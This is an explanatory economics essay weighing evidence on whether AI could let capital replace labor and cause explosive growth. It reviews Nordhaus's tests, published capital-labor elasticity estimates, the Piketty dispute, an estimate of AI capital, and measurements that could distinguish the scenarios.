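The two signs that were present were changing slowly. If capital's share keeps rising by 0.47 points a year, it will reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital, which here includes intellectual property such as research, would need more than a century to reach 80 percent of all capital, and most of the rise in its share came before 1990.

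These two signs are also the most reliable, because they hardly depend on how well statisticians adjust prices for quality. But capital's share can rise for reasons unrelated to computers, since it includes, for example, income from housing. Nordhaus treats his figures as an upper bound on the true rise.

The consumer test is whether people spend more in total on a good when its price falls, which they do if the price elasticity of demand is above one. Nordhaus's regression implies an elasticity of about 0.8 for all periods together and about 1.2 for 1990–2013, though the second estimate is too imprecise to rule out a value of one. Computers fit the higher figure, since their price fell by about 10 percent a year relative to other consumption in the decade after 2000 and their share of spending rose from 2.0 to about 2.6 percent.

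### What the statistics miss

Some people in the technology industry object that official figures leave out most of what computers contribute. Nordhaus replies that businesses buy 77 percent of information technology. If free internet services help an airline fill its planes, for example, the gain appears in the airline's productivity.

Consumers buy the rest, about 2.5 percent of GDP. If the statistics understated productivity growth in that part by 10 percentage points a year, which Nordhaus considers an upper bound, they would understate growth in the whole economy by 0.25 points. (The paper gives 0.025, apparently by mistake.) An error of that size is a fifth of average productivity growth, so it matters more than Nordhaus thought, but it is too small to conceal a takeoff in growth.

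According to Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), official figures understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the country. The shortfall could grow to 2 points by 2028, about as much as income per person normally grows in a year. Much of the missing income is probably profit, in which case the statistics also overstate labor's share of income.

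Trammell and Korinek report that extending Nordhaus's analysis to 2025 does not change his conclusions. Growth is not speeding up, information technology's share of capital is not rising sharply, and other causes can easily explain the modest rise in capital's share of income. In 2024, Americans spent about $0.5 trillion on information-processing equipment, less than 2 percent of GDP.

### Whether machines have begun to reproduce themselves

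National averages could look ordinary even if a small part of the economy were already growing without needing more people. Ray and Mookherjee showed that growth in capital requires full automation only in the industries that make capital. The supply chains for robots and computers are therefore the natural place to look for such growth, and Trammell has found little sign of it there.

The whole supply chain matters, because a factory with no workers may still use parts made by people. Suppose a robot sells for $100,000. The company that assembles it pays $20,000 in wages and $60,000 for parts, and half the price of the parts goes to wages further up the chain. Wages then account for $50,000 of the robot's price. If the assembler replaced all its workers, the price of the parts would still include $30,000 of wages.

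Even if wages made up a very small part of a robot's price, that would not prove that robot production could expand freely. If a few technicians are essential and hard to replace, a shortage of them can stop expansion. A supply chain that expanded many times over without hiring more people or bidding up wages would be better evidence.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how fast such a chain could grow once machines did all the work. It uses government tables that list what each industry buys from the others, and assumes no other improvement in technology. If production concentrated on the industries most important for making more machines, the economy could double in about a year, even after allowing for construction delays and resource depletion.

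For comparison, the whole US economy produces about 41 cents a year per dollar of capital. If people invested all of that output and 5 percent of capital wore out each year, the capital stock would take a little over two years to double. Both figures show how fast an automated economy might grow, but they are not evidence that such automation is near.

### Estimates of the capital–labor elasticity

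Economists estimate the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor from how firms respond when labor becomes more expensive relative to capital. This is difficult because new technology often changes wages and equipment at the same time.

Andrew Young estimated the elasticity industry by industry from US data for 1960–2005 and got about 0.4 to 0.5. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval (2021) compared manufacturing plants in places with different wages. When wages rise, customers also move to plants that use less labor. Including this effect, they estimated an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 for US manufacturing as a whole.

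Sebastian Gechert and colleagues (2022) collected more than 3,000 published estimates of the elasticity, which average 0.9. They found this average far too high, partly because of publication bias. Researchers are less likely to publish estimates near or below zero, which look like mistakes, than estimates that are too high by chance, which look plausible. After correcting for this and for differences in method, they put the elasticity at about 0.3. Trammell and Patel cite another review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which also finds that capital does not easily replace labor in the United States.

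Some economists find an elasticity above one. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman (2014) found that labor's share of income fell more in countries where investment goods became cheaper faster. Cheaper capital raises capital's share only if the elasticity is above one, and they estimate it at about 1.25. Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman traced wealth in rich countries over several centuries. In recent decades, wealth has grown relative to income while capital's share has risen, and Piketty concludes that the elasticity is about 1.3 to 1.6.

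The table shows how far capital could raise output if technology and the number of workers stayed the same. It assumes that capital earns a third of income today.

| Estimate | Elasticity | Highest possible output, compared with today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gechert and colleagues | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| Young | 0.4–0.5 | 1.3 to 1.5 times |
| Oberfield and Raval | 0.5–0.7 | 1.5 to 2.6 times |
| Karabarbounis and Neiman | 1.25 | No limit |
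| Piketty | 1.3–1.6 | No limit |

The lower estimates vary widely, but they all support the second step of the argument about AI, that a shortage of workers limits how much capital can add to output. The evidence for them is also stronger. Gechert and colleagues found that comparisons between countries, such as Karabarbounis and Neiman's, tend to produce higher elasticities.

### The dispute over Piketty

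Piketty's argument about inequality requires a high elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. If capital and labor are gross complements, the rich drive down the return on capital and raise wages as they accumulate it, which limits how unequal incomes can become. If the two are gross substitutes, capital's share keeps rising as the rich save. Trammell and Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future, because AI could make capital a gross substitute for labor.

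They trace his case to one episode in the mid-twentieth century, when Britain and France had less capital relative to output than before or since. If capital and labor were complements, this scarcity should have raised capital's share of income, but the share fell.

Trammell and Patel offer other explanations. Governments regulated capital unusually heavily at the time, and consumers may have shifted toward goods that take less capital to make. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who left out housing and adjusted for depreciation and price changes. In his figures, the stock of capital and its share of income moved in opposite directions, as expected if capital and labor are complements. Among countries with similarly advanced technology, those with more capital per worker also tend to have lower capital shares.

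Another of their objections is less convincing, because an elasticity of 1.6 would not have been enough for capital to sustain growth by itself. They argue that if Piketty were right, capital could already do so, and every improvement in machines would have raised the growth rate permanently. Since growth has been steady, they conclude that he was wrong.

At that elasticity, output per dollar of US capital would fall from 41 cents toward about 2 cents as capital accumulated. A saving rate of 20 percent would then add 0.4 percent a year to the capital stock, far less than the 5 percent that wears out. Machines would have to become 11 times as productive, or about 150 times at an elasticity of 1.25, before capital could keep growing without more workers. Steady growth in the past is therefore compatible with Piketty's elasticity.

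The calculation also bears out Albrecht's reply to Trammell and Patel, that easier substitution alone does not keep capital growing.

### Why automation raises the measured elasticity

Estimates of the capital–labor elasticity can include two responses to higher wages. Firms use more capital in the tasks that machines already do, and they give machines new tasks. The task elasticity excludes the second response, so it is lower.

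In Aghion, Jones and Jones's model, if machines do half of all tasks and the task elasticity is 0.5, wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of capital.

| Tasks that machines do after the wage rise | Increase in capital per worker | Measured capital–labor elasticity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4.9% | 0.50 |
| 51% | 9.2% | 0.92 |
| 52% | 13.6% | 1.34 |

A researcher who looked only at capital and wages would conclude from the last row that capital and labor are gross substitutes, even though tasks replace each other no more easily than in the first row. Something similar may explain Karabarbounis and Neiman's result, if machines became able to do more tasks in the same years and countries where they got cheaper.

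The difference matters most for long-run estimates, which cover periods long enough for firms to automate. If the elasticity is only 0.5 to 0.7 after firms have automated whatever they wanted to, the task elasticity must be even lower, as Jones and Tonetti assumed.

It also means economists could misread a rise in the elasticity over the next few years. They could measure a value above one while firms are handing many tasks to AI, but it would drop again once AI had taken over all the tasks it can do. If people were still essential for the remaining tasks, capital would again run into diminishing returns.

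### What computers have earned

Computers have become much cheaper over a long period, and their share of US income has fallen from about 4.3 to about 3.0 percent. If computers were gross substitutes for everything else in production, and nothing else had changed, their share should have risen as their price fell.

The fall is small compared with the drop in prices, though, because firms now use much more computing. An elasticity of 0.84 between computers and other inputs would explain the fall if computing became ten times cheaper over the period, and an elasticity of 0.92 would explain it if computing became a hundred times cheaper. Part of the increase in computing use comes from giving computers new tasks, so the elasticity for a fixed set of tasks is probably lower.

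This is good evidence that better computers did not make computing dominate the economy. It is much weaker evidence about AI, because most of those computers could only do work that a programmer had specified in advance. A falling income share also does not mean that computers mattered less to people, as Coey's comparison with lighting showed.

### An estimate for AI capital

*AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, tries to measure substitution between AI and labor. It treats AI hardware as a separate kind of capital from buildings and ordinary equipment, and divides workers by whether they have a college degree.

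They first calculate that the price of AI chips, adjusted for speed, memory and power use, fell by 97 percent between 2013 and 2024. Using this price, they estimate that the stock of AI capital grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024, at 2019 prices. The 2024 stock is still less than 5 percent of the value of buildings and other structures.

Their production function combines inputs in stages, and each stage has its own elasticity.

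| Inputs | Elasticity |
| --- | --- |
| College-educated workers and equipment | 0.24 |
| AI capital and the combination of college-educated workers with equipment | 0.89 |
| All of the above and workers without a degree | 2.7 |

On these estimates, AI is barely a complement to educated workers and their equipment. Luduvice and Pinheiro say the uncertainty about λ, the parameter behind the 0.89, is about four times larger once they allow for uncertainty in two numbers they took as given. The elasticity then ranges from roughly 0.83 to 0.96. When they re-estimated the model on resampled data, the elasticity stayed below one every time.

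An elasticity below one limits what AI capital can add. If all other inputs stayed the same, unlimited AI capital would raise the combined contribution of educated workers, equipment and AI by 23 percent, and total output by about 12 percent.

But this limit matters less at present than AI's small weight in production, 2.4 percent of that combined input. A hundredfold increase in AI capital would raise the combined input by 9 percent. If the elasticity were 1.1, there would be no limit, yet the same increase would add only 15 percent. How much AI adds in the near future therefore depends more on whether it can do additional kinds of work, which would raise its weight, than on whether the elasticity is above or below one.

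In one simulation, Luduvice and Pinheiro double AI's weight, and output falls by 1.9 percent in the long run because production relies more on an input that is still scarce. Firms would normally have no reason to adopt a technology that lowers their output, so this simulation is a poor guide to the effect of more capable AI. Halving the price of AI capital, with AI's weight unchanged, raises output by 1 percent.

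The estimate has important limits. The data on AI chips cover too few years, so the study estimates the elasticities using all computers and related equipment, which means an office computer counts as AI capital. The statistical conditions specific to AI use data only from 2013 onward, and most of those years came before AI systems could do much office work. The elasticity of 0.89 is for educated workers and equipment together, so it does not separate AI that replaces a programmer from AI that replaces other machines. The study cannot test how well AI replaces people without a degree, because its function links AI directly only to educated workers and equipment.

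### Can old estimates rule out AI workers?

The data behind all these elasticities come from economies in which machines could do only some human work. Supporters of the argument reply that the data therefore cannot show how well future machines will replace people, and in its simple form this reply is correct. The models of Ray and Mookherjee and of Erdil and Besiroglu show that machines doing people's work can sustain growth even where workers and equipment are complements. The measured elasticities confirm that labor is scarce today and affect how much growth AI workers would bring, but they do not determine whether such workers are possible.

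Machines can substitute perfectly for people in one kind of work without changing the whole economy. Nordhaus describes the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who could add several columns of figures at once and were in great demand. Mechanical calculators ended that demand almost completely. Since then the cost of computing has fallen by about half every year for seven decades, and machines do practically all arithmetic. Labor remained scarce because people moved to other work. AI would have a different effect only if it left people few valuable tasks to move to, or took over new tasks almost as fast as people found them.

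Trammell and Korinek add that if AI automates research first, the economy could change almost abruptly, with little warning in the usual statistics. In that case, ordinary figures today are weak evidence against a rapid change soon, but this version of the argument is also hard to check in advance. Production of chips, robots and power equipment would still have to expand, so supply chains may show signs of the change before national growth or the labor share does.

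### Observations that would count

Several measurements could distinguish an economy that still depends on labor from one in which capital is replacing it.

| Observation | If labor is still the limit | If capital is replacing labor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Return on capital when capital per worker doubles | Falls by 37% at an elasticity of one, and by 64% at 0.5 | Falls little or not at all |
| Computing's share of income as computing gets cheaper | Falls or levels off | Keeps rising |
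| Human work needed along the whole chain to build another robot or chip | Grows with production | Approaches zero |
| Aim of most research | To save labor | To make machines more productive |

The returns in the first row assume that technology stays the same. In practice, better technology also supports returns, so economists would have to separate out its effect. They would also have to look at returns on all capital together, because very high returns at a few data centers might only reflect a chip shortage and could fall quickly once the shortage ended.

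A similar caution applies to the second row. Companies invest in computing based on what they expect to earn later, so investment can surge long before computing earns a large share of income. The income from computers and AI is therefore more informative than spending on data centers.

The last row is based on the incentive to improve whichever input is scarce, which Trammell and Korinek describe. Inventors have mostly tried to save labor, and Trammell and Patel take this as a sign that labor has been the limiting input. Much AI research already aims to make chips and software more efficient, but that alone is weak evidence that labor is becoming less scarce, since companies have improved computers for decades without that happening.

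If AI became very cheap and common while its share of income shrank and wages rose quickly in the jobs it could not do, that would be strong evidence against the argument. This pattern would be the Baumol effect, with people supplying the scarce tasks. But a few years of it would not settle the question, because wages also rise before they collapse in Korinek and Suh's model.

GDP growth is a less decisive measure than it seems. Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that technological progress could accelerate enormously with little change in real GDP growth. *Tracking the economic singularity*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, follows up Nordhaus's question. It concentrates on direct economic effects and leaves out more speculative early indicators. Measures of direct effects are harder to dispute, but they may change only after robots and chips have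 begun to multiply with little human work.
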